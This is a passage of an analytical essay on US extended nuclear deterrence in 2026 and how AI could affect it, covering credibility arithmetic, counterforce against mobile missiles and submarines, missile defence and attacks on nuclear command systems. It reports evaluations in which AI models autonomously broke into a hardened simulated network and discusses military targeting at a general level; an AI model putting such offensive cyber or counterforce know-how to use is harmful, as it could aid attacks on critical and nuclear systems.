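# Extended Deterrence and AI Arms Races Between Major Powers

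## What is extended deterrence, and why is it hard to believe?

Extended deterrence means discouraging an attack on an ally by threatening to respond on the ally's behalf, with nuclear weapons if necessary. The state that makes this promise is called the guarantor. The United States has been the main guarantor since the early 1950s, first for Western Europe and then for allies in Asia, and its promise is known as the "nuclear umbrella". The adversary (today Russia, China or North Korea) must believe that an attack could draw in the guarantor. The ally must believe this too, or it will look for protection elsewhere. Strategists call convincing the ally "assurance".

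The United States, China and Russia are also competing in artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that search satellite images for targets, steer drones or advise commanders. That competition may make American promises to defend allies easier or harder to believe. People found those promises hard to believe long before the technology existed, for reasons that begin with how deterrence works.

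### Threats on someone else's behalf

Deterring an opponent means persuading it that it would be worse off acting than doing nothing. Deterrence by punishment does this by threatening retaliation. A Soviet leader thinking of sending tanks into West Germany had to consider the risk of nuclear strikes on Soviet cities. Deterrence by denial works by convincing the opponent that its attack would fail. Anti-ship missiles along a coast, for example, discourage an invasion by sea whether or not anyone would retaliate afterwards.

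A threat of nuclear punishment is most believable when a state makes it in its own defence and has a secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can retaliate after absorbing an enemy's first strike. Missile submarines hidden at sea are the usual example. But when both sides have a secure second strike, a guarantor that uses nuclear weapons to defend an ally risks the destruction of its own cities. *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (van Hooft, 2026) quotes the political scientist Richard Betts on this point: "once basic deterrence becomes mutual, it negates extended deterrence by definition".

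Europeans saw the problem in 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, showing that its rockets could reach America. In 1961 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, asked whether the United States would trade New York for Paris. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked a few years later that nobody seemed to doubt that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France. As van Hooft explains, the stakes in such a war are existential for the ally and probably for the aggressor, but not for a guarantor an ocean away, which could save itself by standing aside. Allies call the fear that it would do so "decoupling".

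American governments tried to solve this problem in several ways. They put soldiers on allied soil, some as tripwire forces, troops whose deaths would draw the guarantor into the war. The Western garrison in West Berlin could not have held the city against the Soviet army, but an attack on it would have killed Americans. Washington also placed nuclear weapons in allied countries, with more than 7,000 in Western Europe by 1966 (Creedon 2026, *Extended Nuclear Deterrence*). Under nuclear sharing, allied aircraft would have carried some of these weapons in wartime, and NATO's Nuclear Planning Group gave allies insight into American planning. Superior conventional forces and smaller nuclear weapons were meant to give a president options between surrender and all-out nuclear war. Finally, the United States pursued damage limitation, reducing the harm an enemy's nuclear forces could do by attacking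 those forces or shooting down their missiles. If American cities were safer, a president would have less reason to abandon an ally.

These remedies had drawbacks. An adversary that sees its second strike in danger will build more weapons to protect it. The soldiers were such a strong signal, van Hooft observes, that allies came to read any movement of American troops between regions as the start of abandonment.

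### How little credibility deters, and how much reassures

A small calculation shows why a doubtful promise can still keep the peace. Suppose an attacker would gain G if the guarantor stood aside and lose C if the guarantor intervened, and suppose the attacker puts the probability of intervention at p. Leaving the ally alone is worth zero. The attack is then worth, on average,

(1 − p) × G − p × C

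and the attacker does better to stay at home when that sum is negative, which is to say when

p > G / (G + C).

With G = 10 and C = 190, the threshold is 10/200, or 5%. A guarantor that will very probably back down still deters, because the attacker would lose nineteen times as much if the guarantor didn't back down as it would gain if the guarantor did.

Denis Healey, Britain's defence secretary in the 1960s, used the same figure when he said that 5% credibility of American retaliation was enough to deter the Russians, but that it took 95% to reassure the Europeans. The higher number makes sense for an ally because it plans for the day when deterrence has failed and the attack has come. Suppose that abandonment would then mean a loss of 200, and that an alternative which removed the danger (its own arsenal, perhaps, or a settlement with the adversary) would mean a loss of 10. Relying on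 the guarantor is better only if (1 − p) × 200 is less than 10, so p, the chance that the guarantor responds, has to exceed 95%. These values were chosen to reproduce Healey's figure, and an ally that thinks an attack is less likely needs a lower p. If it puts the chance of an attack at one in ten, p has to exceed 50%, which is still ten times the 5% needed to deter the attacker.

The 5% threshold also depends on the attacker expecting a catastrophe. If Russia seized a border town and expected a limited reply, with a loss of 30 rather than 190, the threshold would rise to 25%. The threshold also rises if the attacker's leader expects to lose by waiting. If doing nothing would mean a loss of 10, the guarantor would need 10% rather than 5%. No one outside the adversary's leadership can observe p, because it is a belief held by a few people, and it may differ a good deal from what the guarantor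 would actually do.

The distinction between the two sums helps clarify a 2026 dispute. The American scholars Jennifer Lind and Daryl Press argued in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* that the umbrella was "broken" and that it no longer made sense for the United States to fight a major nuclear war for distant allies. Rühle (2026), who wrote *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence* after three decades on NATO's staff, replies that they pose the wrong question. No president would ever trade New York for London or Seoul, and none should, since a president's first duty is to defend the president's own country. The United States promises only that it will not rule out a nuclear response. Rühle's argument is strong where adversaries are concerned, because a response that nobody can rule out amounts to a small p, and a small p may be enough to deter them. Allies are harder to satisfy with such a promise.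 Rühle partly concedes this by adding that the umbrella's strength will depend on the general health of the alliance, which was poor in 2026.

### The guarantees in 2026

More than 30 countries rely on the American nuclear umbrella. Most belong to NATO, the alliance of 32 European and North American states, and the main Asian and Pacific beneficiaries are Japan, South Korea and Australia. Chomsky summarises the Congressional Research Service's description of the arrangements in *CRS report says U.S. extended nuclear deterrence faces new questions*. The United States keeps B61 gravity bombs under its own control at allied bases in Europe, for American and some allied aircraft to carry. It withdrew its last nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991, and Creedon writes that the only ones it now deploys in Asia are aboard submarines. A nuclear-armed cruise missile for submarines should join them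 by 2032. The United States and South Korea also created a Nuclear Consultative Group after a joint declaration in 2023.

The American commitment to Europe changed in January 2026, when the Pentagon published a new National Defense Strategy. American forces would concentrate on the homeland and the Indo-Pacific, while allies elsewhere would take primary responsibility for their own defence, with "critical but more limited support" from the United States, as quoted by DW. Analysts disagree about the strategy's nuclear commitments. The Congressional Research Service found no explicit mention of extended deterrence in it. Van Hooft reads the strategy as continuing the nuclear guarantee to NATO, and Creedon found a brief reference concerning NATO and almost nothing else.

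Elbridge Colby made the clearest statement of the promise in February, when he told NATO's defence ministers: "We will continue to provide the U.S. extended nuclear deterrent" (*Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*). Under his plan, Europe would field most of the forces needed to deter or defeat a conventional attack, and the United States would supply nuclear weapons and a narrower set of conventional capabilities. Colby argues that the United States may face wars in two regions at once and cannot be the main conventional defender in both, so a promise that assumed otherwise would be hollow. His argument has some merit, because European armies strong enough to stop an invasion would deter by denial, which does not depend on a president's willingness to risk an American city. But van Hooft argues that fewer Americans in harm's way means less American "skin in the game".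 Deterrence would then depend more on a nuclear promise that was harder to believe.

It is still unsettled how many American troops will leave Europe, and President Donald Trump will make the final decision. Colby has been leading a review of American forces there, and in the August *Remarks by Under Secretary of War for Policy Elbridge Colby*, he told NATO's governing council that he had no fixed outcome in mind. Allies had earlier feared a cut of 25,000 troops, but by November they expected a cut of about 5,000 from roughly 80,000, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026). Most of the cuts would be in Germany, while the countries bordering Russia would get more troops. Congress has barred the Pentagon from going below 76,000 without consulting allies and analysing the risks, and a cut of 5,000 would bring the total very close to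 that limit. The expected cut is smaller partly because the United States has needed its European bases for its war with Iran. Troops kept in Germany for that war are as much at risk from a Russian attack as any others there, but they may leave when the war ends.

The dispute over Greenland strained NATO in ways that troop numbers do not measure. Greenland is a self-governing territory of Denmark, a NATO member, and Trump repeatedly threatened to annex it. *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark* (Sutherland, 2026) recounts that early in the year he also threatened tariffs on European allies until they gave way, and suggested that the United States might leave NATO. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, warned that a takeover would end the alliance. On 22 September the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that lets the United States open more bases and leaves the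 island under Danish control. *Trump signs US-Denmark-Greenland agreement to bolster Arctic security after prolonged tensions* (Amiri and Keaten, 2026) reports that Trump would not answer when asked whether acquiring Greenland was now ruled out. It quotes a Greenlandic member of the Danish parliament as saying that "a lot of trust has been tested".

The agreement will put more American troops on allied soil, which should strengthen the guarantee by the logic of the tripwire. But the ally's calculation assumes that the worst the guarantor might do is fail to help, and for some months Denmark had to consider that the United States might attack it. The war with Iran added to the strain. Van Hooft writes that the United States and Israel began it without notifying allies, and that Washington then rebuked those allies for not sending their navies to the Persian Gulf. It is much harder to tell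 whether any of this changed minds in Moscow, because Russian leaders have every reason to misreport their view of the American guarantee. On Healey's figures, a loss of confidence large enough to alarm Copenhagen could leave them as cautious as before.

### France's offer, and the talk of new arsenals

France has moved furthest to fill the gap. On 2 March 2026, President Emmanuel Macron announced a doctrine of "forward deterrence" (*dissuasion avancée*) at the Île Longue submarine base. He also announced an increase in French warheads, which CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* describes as the first since 1992. Allies would join French nuclear exercises, and French nuclear-capable aircraft would fly over allied territory and sometimes deploy there. *Sovereign, yet forward-oriented towards Europe* (2026), from the Warsaw think tank OSW, lists Germany, Poland, the Netherlands, Belgium, Denmark,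 Greece and Sweden as partners. The Greek newspaper To Vima also includes Britain, which has its own nuclear weapons and had agreed in July 2025 to coordinate more closely with France.

Macron presented all this as a complement to NATO, not a replacement, a point that both the Egmont Institute's *Dissuasion avancée* and Marcuz (2026), in *How France's new nuclear doctrine strengthens NATO*, stress. The French president alone would still decide on nuclear use. Allies must therefore ask whether a French president would risk Paris for them, as they have long asked whether an American president would risk New York. Geography makes the French promise somewhat easier to believe, since a war in Poland would affect France sooner than the United States. But the balance of forces makes it harder to believe, because before the announced increase France had about 300 warheads and Britain about 225, against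 more than 4,300 in Russia. According to the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Time for Strategic Clarity*, France sizes its arsenal by what it needs to inflict unacceptable damage on a state that threatens its vital interests, not by other countries' forces.

Strategists have long disagreed about whether that is enough to defend an ally. The American strategists Pranay Vaddi and Vipin Narang hold that a guarantor must be able to limit damage to itself. They argue that without this ability, a French or British response to limited Russian nuclear use on an ally's territory would bring an overwhelming attack on France or Britain, and that Russia knows this. The British historian Lawrence Freedman answers that the French and British arsenals would still pose a risk no Russian leader could ignore. In the attacker's sum, Freedman relies on a large C to make up for a modest p, while Vaddi and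 Narang doubt that p would stay above the threshold once Russia threatened to strike Paris.

Lind and Press have proposed that American, British and French leaders each hold a key to NATO's nuclear weapons, so that the decision to use them would not depend on a single leader. Any one of the three could authorise their use. Rühle doubts that France would ever launch in NATO's name if the United States and Britain opposed it.

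An ally that trusts none of these promises can consider building its own nuclear weapons. West Germany, Italy, Norway, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all considered or began nuclear programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s, and a main purpose of the umbrella was to make them stop. In 1969, West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which binds most states not to acquire nuclear weapons, only on condition that American protection continued.

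The debate over whether allies should acquire their own nuclear weapons is liveliest in South Korea. Van Hooft describes both South Korea and Japan as latent nuclear powers, able to build a weapon if they chose, where some of the elite and some of the public favour doing so. Officials in both countries have publicly discussed nuclear options, but Chomsky reports that both governments say they do not want their own weapons and ask for stronger American guarantees instead. The new American strategy gives Seoul a particular reason to worry. According to CSIS's *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, the strategy treats North Korea as a threat mainly to South Korea and Japan, and concentrates on the missiles that could reach the United States. Lind and Press think Washington should let Seoul acquire nuclear weapons, help it do so safely, and station tactical nuclear weapons in South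 Korea during the transition. Rühle finds the plan self-defeating because it uses new deployments to support the same guarantee that its proponents call a bluff.

Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said in 2025 that the country must reach for the most modern capabilities, including those related to nuclear weapons. Building its own nuclear weapons would be difficult for Poland. It has no plants to enrich uranium or separate plutonium, it would have to break the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and a handful of bombs would not survive a Russian first strike. Russia would also have years to attack the programme before it produced a weapon, as the United States attacked Iran's enrichment facilities in 2025. Van Hooft therefore expects allies to make technical preparations rather than rush to build a weapon. Many allies are also buying long-range conventional missiles. These may reduce their interest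 in nuclear weapons, but would also provide much of the delivery system if a government later decided to build them.

### Where AI comes in

Hardly any of this doubt comes from AI. Worry about decoupling dates from 1957. It returned in Asia in the early 2000s, when North Korea began building missiles that could reach the United States, as Brad Roberts recalls in the preface to Gasser (2025), in *Toward a New Strategic Approach to U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*. China's nuclear build-up then created what Gasser calls the "two-nuclear-peer problem": if Russia and China both went to war, the United States might have to abandon one region or rely more on nuclear weapons to defend it. The Greenland dispute, the war with Iran and Trump's contradictory statements about allies are political causes of doubt. All these causes would amply explain a fall in allied confidence between 2020 and 2026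 without AI, so a claim that AI has weakened or strengthened the nuclear umbrella needs evidence that separates its effect from theirs.

AI could still change both calculations. If it helped the United States find and destroy an adversary's nuclear forces, American cities would face less danger in a war over an ally, so the adversary would have reason to raise its estimate of p. Drones might make an attack on an ally more likely to fail, but using them in place of troops could weaken the guarantor's visible commitment by removing the tripwire, since its public would have no dead soldiers to avenge. AI could also make the adversary's threats more credible. An adversary that automated part of its nuclear retaliation might persuade an American president that it would not hold back, which would lower p.

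The remaining route is trust within the alliance. An ally that depends on American AI to warn of an attack or choose targets has to consider whether Washington would keep the service running in a war it did not want to join. If the ally doubts this, its own estimate of p could fall even if the adversary's did not change.

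## Could AI make nuclear forces easier to destroy, and would that strengthen the umbrella?

In a 2025 interview with ChinaTalk podcast host Schneider, Vipin Narang, who oversaw nuclear deterrence policy at the Pentagon under President Joe Biden, described damage limitation as the core of extended deterrence. The main way to limit damage is counterforce, which means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. Counterforce depends on finding well-hidden targets, and AI can search far more data than human analysts. How much this would strengthen the umbrella depends partly on what a president stands to lose.

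Suppose that saving the ally is worth V to the president, that a nuclear exchange would cost the United States D, and that fighting for the ally carries a probability r of such an exchange. Fighting makes sense only if r × D is less than V, which is to say when

r < V / D.

With V = 5 and D = 100, the president would accept a risk of up to 5%. If counterforce and missile defence cut D to 20, the president would accept up to 25%. An adversary that knew this would have to raise its estimate of p, the probability that the guarantor intervenes.

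Strategists disagree about whether destroying most of an arsenal would reduce D by nearly that much. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described the disagreement on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. Most academic theorists answer that if even a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the devastation would be so great that "winning" the exchange would mean little. If that tenth did 80% of the harm a president cares about, D would fall only from 100 to 80, and the acceptable risk would rise only from 5% to about 6%. The answer depends on how much loss a particular leader would bear for a particular ally, so better technology can't settle the disagreement.

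The ability to limit damage could also make war more likely. An adversary that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has reason to fire them early in a crisis, or to build many more in peacetime, and either response would put American cities back in danger.

### The odds of a disarming strike

In 2006 the American political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press warned that the age of mutual assured destruction, in which both sides have a secure second strike, was ending. They repeated the warning seventeen years later, as American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) summarise their reasoning in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*: missiles have become more accurate and forces harder to conceal, and AI and robotics could let an attacker track an enemy's weapons in real time and strike them quickly. Press also co-wrote, with Jennifer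 Lind, the 2026 article that called the umbrella broken, so he apparently does not think better counterforce has fixed it.

Some simple probability shows how good a disarming strike would have to be. If an attacker destroys each of N weapons independently with probability q, the average number of survivors is

N × (1 − q)

and the probability that none survives is

q^N.

| Weapons (N) | Chance of destroying each (q) | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
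|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 300 | 99% | 3 | 5% |

Raising q from 95% to 99% against 100 weapons would be a remarkable achievement, but the attacker would still probably face retaliation. To have a 90% chance of destroying all 100, it would need a q of about 99.9%. At a q of 99%, the defender can cut the attacker's chance of complete success from 37% to 5% by tripling the number of weapons, without better technology. For someone who believes in damage limitation, though, the average number of survivors is what matters, and a q of 95% would leave an average of only five weapons out of 100.

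These figures assume that each weapon's fate is independent of the others', which is doubtful. All the launchers might share the same flaw in their radios, or the attacker's software might mistake the same kind of decoy for a launcher every time. In an extreme case, a single hidden factor would decide the whole outcome, with a 95% chance that the strike destroys all 100 weapons and a 5% chance that it destroys none and the attacker faces the whole arsenal. The average number of survivors would still be five, but the chance of complete success would be 95% instead of 0.6%. An attacker could not easily find out whether the weapons' fates were linked in this way, because it cannot rehearse the strike against the real forces.

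A count of weapons also doesn't show how different they are. Winter-Levy points out that a single missile submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that destroyed every silo and truck but missed one submarine would have achieved very little.

### Finding missiles on trucks

Russia and China carry some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. They hide the trucks in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting, and move them at night or under cloud. An attacker has to find the trucks deep inside enemy territory and destroy nearly all of them at about the same time. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) reports that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing their spending on the problem.

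AI seems best suited to this task. As Winter-Levy explains, the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review. China parades its launchers through Beijing, which gives engineers pictures they can use to train software to recognise them. In most public models of such an attack, the attacker fires nuclear warheads across the whole area where a launcher might be, so the software would not need to locate each launcher exactly. AI could make the area that has to be bombarded much smaller.

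The area an attacker must cover depends on how long the truck has been out of sight. At 60 kilometres an hour, a truck that disappears for 30 minutes could be anywhere within 30 kilometres. If one warhead wrecks trucks within 4 kilometres, covering that circle takes at least 56 warheads. After a gap of five minutes, the radius is only 5 kilometres and a few warheads would cover it. Roads and terrain would reduce both warhead counts, but the area still grows with the square of the gap, so shortening the gap helps the attacker a great deal.

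Software that recognises trucks faster does not by itself close the gaps. A satellite in low orbit passes over a place only briefly, so an attacker would need many more satellites or aircraft to watch continuously. In a sample research proposal published by The Stanton Foundation, the applicant argues that pessimists about survivability have played down regular gaps of tens of minutes, during which launchers could repeatedly move tens of kilometres unseen. The attacking missile's flight time creates another gap. A land-based missile takes nearly 30 minutes to travel between the United States and Russia or China, so even a truck seen at the moment of firing could be far away when the warhead arrived. The attacker would have to fire from much closer or correct the warhead's aim in flight.

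The defender's countermeasures are cheap by comparison, and they don't require it to match the attacker's AI. Lalwani cites work by Thomas MacDonald, whose doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, examined remote sensing and strategic stability. A defender can hang netting over roads and build decoy vehicles that look and move like launchers. It can also drive the real launchers faster, and in a war it could shoot down satellites to create gaps in coverage.

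### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are harder to find than trucks because seawater blocks radar and almost all other electromagnetic signals. Searchers rely mainly on sound, and only low-frequency sound travels far. The ocean bends and scatters sound, ships and animals add noise, and engineers design submarines to be quiet. Nuclear submarines have occasionally collided because neither crew detected the other.

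AI could help find submarines by picking out faint patterns in data from thousands of noisy sensors, as long as some signal reaches them. It could combine sonar with detectors that measure how a steel hull disturbs the earth's magnetic field, and with satellite radar that looks for slight wakes on the surface. Uncrewed vehicles could extend the search. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only one combination, using AI to process passive sonar data, offered a real improvement. Sanchez expects the gain to be incremental and sees no meaningful near-term threat to submarines that can survive today.

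*Transparent Oceans?*, by researchers at the Australian National University, reaches a much gloomier conclusion, that hiding missile submarines may become impossible. Their summary, ANU's *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (2020), warns that the submarines' advantages are "likely to evaporate". Much of the disagreement comes from the dates. The Australian team looked ahead to the 2050s and considered broad areas of science rather than particular devices, while Sanchez asked what identifiable technologies can do soon. A navy ordering submarines that will serve for decades has to take the longer forecast seriously, but that forecast is of little use for assessing a crisis over Taiwan in 2027.

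An article in the UK Defence Journal suggests that by the 2030s ships, aircraft and uncrewed vessels could jointly track submarines in real time, making the oceans as transparent as radar made the skies in the last century. This would take an enormous fleet. Uncrewed underwater vehicles have limited endurance and can communicate secretly only over short distances, and some sensors would have to sit in waters where the other side could sabotage them.

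Geography makes some submarines more vulnerable than others. American boats sail directly into the open Atlantic and Pacific, but Soviet boats were noisier and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy tracked them better than most people realised, but never well enough to destroy them all at once. Russia and China now rely on defended home waters in the Barents Sea and the South China Sea, which Clark, a naval analyst at the Hudson Institute, calls bastions. A bastion leaves a smaller area to search, but the defender can also use its own ships, aircraft and sensors there. Stefanick (2025) points out in *Undersea nuclear forces* that the technologies that could threaten a missile submarine can also protect it from whatever is hunting it. Winter-Levy reports that Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable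 for at least another 20 years.

A breakthrough in detection might not favour America's allies. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on a small fleet of submarines. If Russia learned to track submarines, the British contribution to Europe's protection would weaken sooner than the American one, because the United States also has bombers and missiles in silos.

### Shooting down what survives

Missile defence can also reduce D, by stopping weapons that the first strike missed. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on a national missile shield, now called Golden Dome. Such a system has less than half an hour to detect a launch, track perhaps hundreds of objects moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Winter-Levy cites a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for a system that might block North Korea's long-range missiles but could not stop a full-scale Russian attack.

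AI could predict a missile's path more quickly and compare readings from several sensors to tell warheads from decoys. It might also help engineers design lighter interceptors. But space has no air to slow lighter objects, so a balloon and a heavy warhead travel along the same path. Software has to separate them by subtler signs such as heat and motion, and it needs examples to learn from. An adversary can hide its decoys from foreign sensors, or run misleading missile tests so that the software learns to look for the wrong signs. Decoys also tend to cost much less than interceptors.

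CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* questions how well decoys work. It notes that most writing on the subject relies on an assessment from 25 years ago, and that American-built defences in Ukraine have intercepted Russian missiles that carried countermeasures. This is a fair warning against assuming that any country can easily fool a defence. But those missiles had shorter ranges and arrived in far smaller numbers than the missiles Russia would use in a nuclear attack on the United States.

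Even an imperfect missile defence becomes more useful after a first strike. Suppose that the strike destroys each of 100 missiles with a probability of 95%, and that the defence then stops 80% of those that survive and launch. Each missile has a 5% chance of surviving and, if it does, a 20% chance of getting through, so its overall chance of getting through is 1%. The chance that none gets through is therefore 37%, the same as for a first strike with a q of 99% and no defence. Russia and China worry about American defences that could never stop their whole arsenals, because those defences might one day need to stop only the missiles that survived an American first strike.

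Nuclear-armed states also have ways around a missile shield. The political scientist James Fearon lists several in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by the research organisation RAND. Hypersonic missiles and weapons released from orbit can change course unpredictably. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that would avoid missile defences, apparently in part because the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting such defences. A desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities, but it would have to trust agents with nuclear weapons far from home.

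### Attacking the chain of command

An attacker would not need to find every weapon if it could stop the order to retaliate. US nuclear command and control consists of more than 150 systems, including radars, command posts, radio links and satellites that look for the heat of missile launches. AI might help an attacker track mobile or airborne command posts. It would help little against a bunker 700 metres underground, because the bunker's location may already be known and it could survive a direct nuclear hit.

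Winter-Levy considers cyber attack the most plausible way for AI to weaken nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. It is the clearest case where the survivors calculation could mislead, because a flaw in shared software might disable many launchers together. The effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons by other means during the delay.

The evidence that AI can break into computer networks became much stronger in December 2026. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into the British government body's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The designers had not planted any route for the models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the newer model succeeded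 in all 12 attempts, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. An older OpenAI model failed every time. The institute's earlier tests had used small, undefended networks and had given the models their initial access.

The institute said that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical". OpenAI applies this label to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test made success easier because OpenAI's safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The earlier of the two models also appears to have limits. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, reports that it solved 39% of the hard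 challenges on real software and hardware and none in the hardest category, "Elite".

These scores have risen so quickly that it would be unwise to rely on that ceiling lasting. The better reason for caution is that nuclear command systems differ from company networks in ways that greater skill may not overcome. Engineers keep much of the nuclear system physically separate from the internet (air-gapped), so a model can't probe those parts over the internet. Some channels use different software and radio frequencies from others, and some equipment is not digital at all. Isolation is imperfect. The Stuxnet sabotage software reached isolated control systems at an Iranian enrichment plant around 2010, and some nuclear links must use radio because submarines and trucks have to receive orders. But an attacker would still need a spy, a corrupted component or a radio path for each separate channel.

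An attacker would also have to succeed on a chosen day without having tried the attack before. The models in the British test could experiment, fail and try again for hours. Someone probing a real nuclear network risks discovery, and the other side could take the intrusion for the start of a first strike. Practising on a replica helps only if the attacker knows what to copy. Cutting off orders from the capital might not prevent retaliation either, because British submarine commanders carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which they open if they judge that an attack has destroyed the country. The British test therefore gives nuclear powers good reason to inspect their systems for forgotten connections, but it can't show whether anyone could disable those systems in a war.

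### Using AI to hide

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, has made the fullest case against the idea that AI favours the side trying to find its opponent's nuclear weapons. His *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that the defender can also use AI to plan deception. Software could choose which trucks to move, what radio traffic the decoys should send and which false patterns would most confuse the attacker's models. If 100 real launchers travel among 900 convincing decoys, the attacker has to tell them apart or attack all 1,000 vehicles. Fearon adds that a commander can defeat prediction simply by choosing at random. If the commander picks a hiding place by tossing a coin in private, even a superhuman intelligence could not work out the choice beforehand.

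Geist also makes a stronger claim, that combining the necessary sensor data may be computationally intractable: the calculation would grow so fast with the number of objects that no possible computer could finish it. Winter-Levy is unsure about this claim. Results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and an attacker might do well enough with an approximation. But even an approximation that was right about 95% of launchers, which would be an excellent result for an intelligence agency, would leave the attacker with almost no chance of escaping retaliation.

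The strongest challenge to the sceptics is that most countermeasures work only if the defender adopts them before the attacker strikes. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make a disarming strike possible. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI advances faster than a defender can adapt, the defender's forces could be unusually exposed for dangerous periods. A defender can see an opponent building a missile shield or filling the sea with sensors, but it may not notice new software that reads satellite images the opponent already collects, and so may not know that it needs to move its launchers differently.

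Even then, a leader would have to act on the software's output. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe a report that an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. If the system were wrong about one submarine, many cities could be destroyed, and the United States did not launch a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union even when it alone had the bomb. For these reasons, Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely. He worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to fire.

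### How adversaries would respond

The adversary raises its estimate of p only if it knows that AI has made the guarantor better at destroying its weapons, but once it knows, it can start building decoys and moving its launchers differently. A secret capability might save lives in a war, but it would not discourage an attack on an ally. The guarantor could hint at its abilities without revealing the method. The uncertainty might make the adversary more careful for a while, but it might also lead it to prepare for the worst, or even to consider attacking the AI programme.

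China's build-up may be an example of preparing for the worst. Seitz and Sukin (2025), in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence*, cite a contested Pentagon estimate that China could have 1,500 operational warheads by 2035, and argue that American reliance on nuclear deterrence may encourage China to modernise its forces to survive a first strike. China has other possible motives, including status and its ambitions over Taiwan, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole increase to fear of American counterforce, let alone to AI. But building more weapons does reduce the counterforce threat, as the survivors calculation shows, and FPRI gives this as the reason better tracking leads to arms races.

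Other precautions could raise the risk of an accident. A government that fears for its communications might let junior commanders launch without further orders. It might keep its trucks moving at higher speeds, or cut the radio traffic it uses to control them. Crisis stability would also decline. Suppose a Chinese leader receives an uncertain warning of an American attack. If 80 of 100 weapons would survive, the leader can wait to see whether the warning is false, but if only five would survive, waiting risks losing nearly the whole deterrent if the warning is real.

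Seitz and Sukin propose relying more on conventional counterforce, meaning precise non-nuclear weapons that can destroy nuclear ones, while keeping the American nuclear arsenal in the background. Allies could contribute, and a president would not have to order nuclear use to protect them. AI that locates launchers would help conventional weapons most, since a conventional missile has to land much closer to its target than a nuclear one. The guarantor's threat would be easier to believe because carrying it out would be less terrible. However, a Chinese commander about to lose a nuclear missile would feel much the same pressure to fire it whether the incoming warhead was nuclear or conventional.

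### Which promises would become easier to believe?

The benefits would be largest against North Korea, whose arsenal is much smaller than China's or Russia's. If North Korea had 20 missiles able to reach the United States, and a first strike had a 95% chance of destroying each one, the chance that none survived would be 36%. With a defence that stopped 80% of the survivors, the chance that none got through would be 82%. A president facing those odds might well take greater risks for South Korea or Japan than one facing 300 Chinese missiles. But the calculation covers only missiles aimed at American cities. Seoul is within range of North Korea's conventional artillery and shorter-range missiles, so North Korea could still devastate South Korea in retaliation for a strike that protected the United States. South Koreans might find the American promise to defend them more believable and also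 be more afraid of the war that keeping it would involve.

Against Russia and China, the more likely result is that AI raises the average number of weapons an American strike would destroy, while both countries add missiles and decoys to restore the number that would survive. A temporary American advantage could make Moscow or Beijing somewhat more cautious about attacking an ally. It could also shorten the time their leaders were willing to wait in a crisis, and no one has good evidence about which effect would be larger.

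Better counterforce would also address only some of allies' doubts. It would ease the old fear of decoupling, because the United States would have less to lose by fighting. But Narang told Schneider that allies in 2025 were questioning what he calls the "software" of extended deterrence, whether the United States would choose to fight for them at all, and not the "hardware", American capability. In the president's sum, AI could lower D, the damage from a nuclear exchange, but it would not raise V, the value the president places on the ally.

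## Do uncrewed and autonomous forces protect and reassure allies as well as soldiers do?

American soldiers stationed on an ally's territory help to defeat an attack and also act as a tripwire. Uncrewed systems might be good at helping to defeat an attack, since a factory can replace them faster than an army can train soldiers. It is harder to see how they could act as a tripwire with nobody aboard.

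Most of the uncrewed systems that armies used in 2026 were remotely piloted, meaning a person steered them from a distance. An autonomous system can select actions without a human command for each one. The difference matters because most experiments on drones and crises concern remotely piloted systems, while some plans for defending Taiwan depend on autonomous ones.

The attacker's sum can take account of both jobs. In its simplest form, it assumes that an attack succeeds whenever the guarantor stands aside. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability s, and that the attacker loses F if it fails. If the guarantor stands aside, the attack is then worth, on average,

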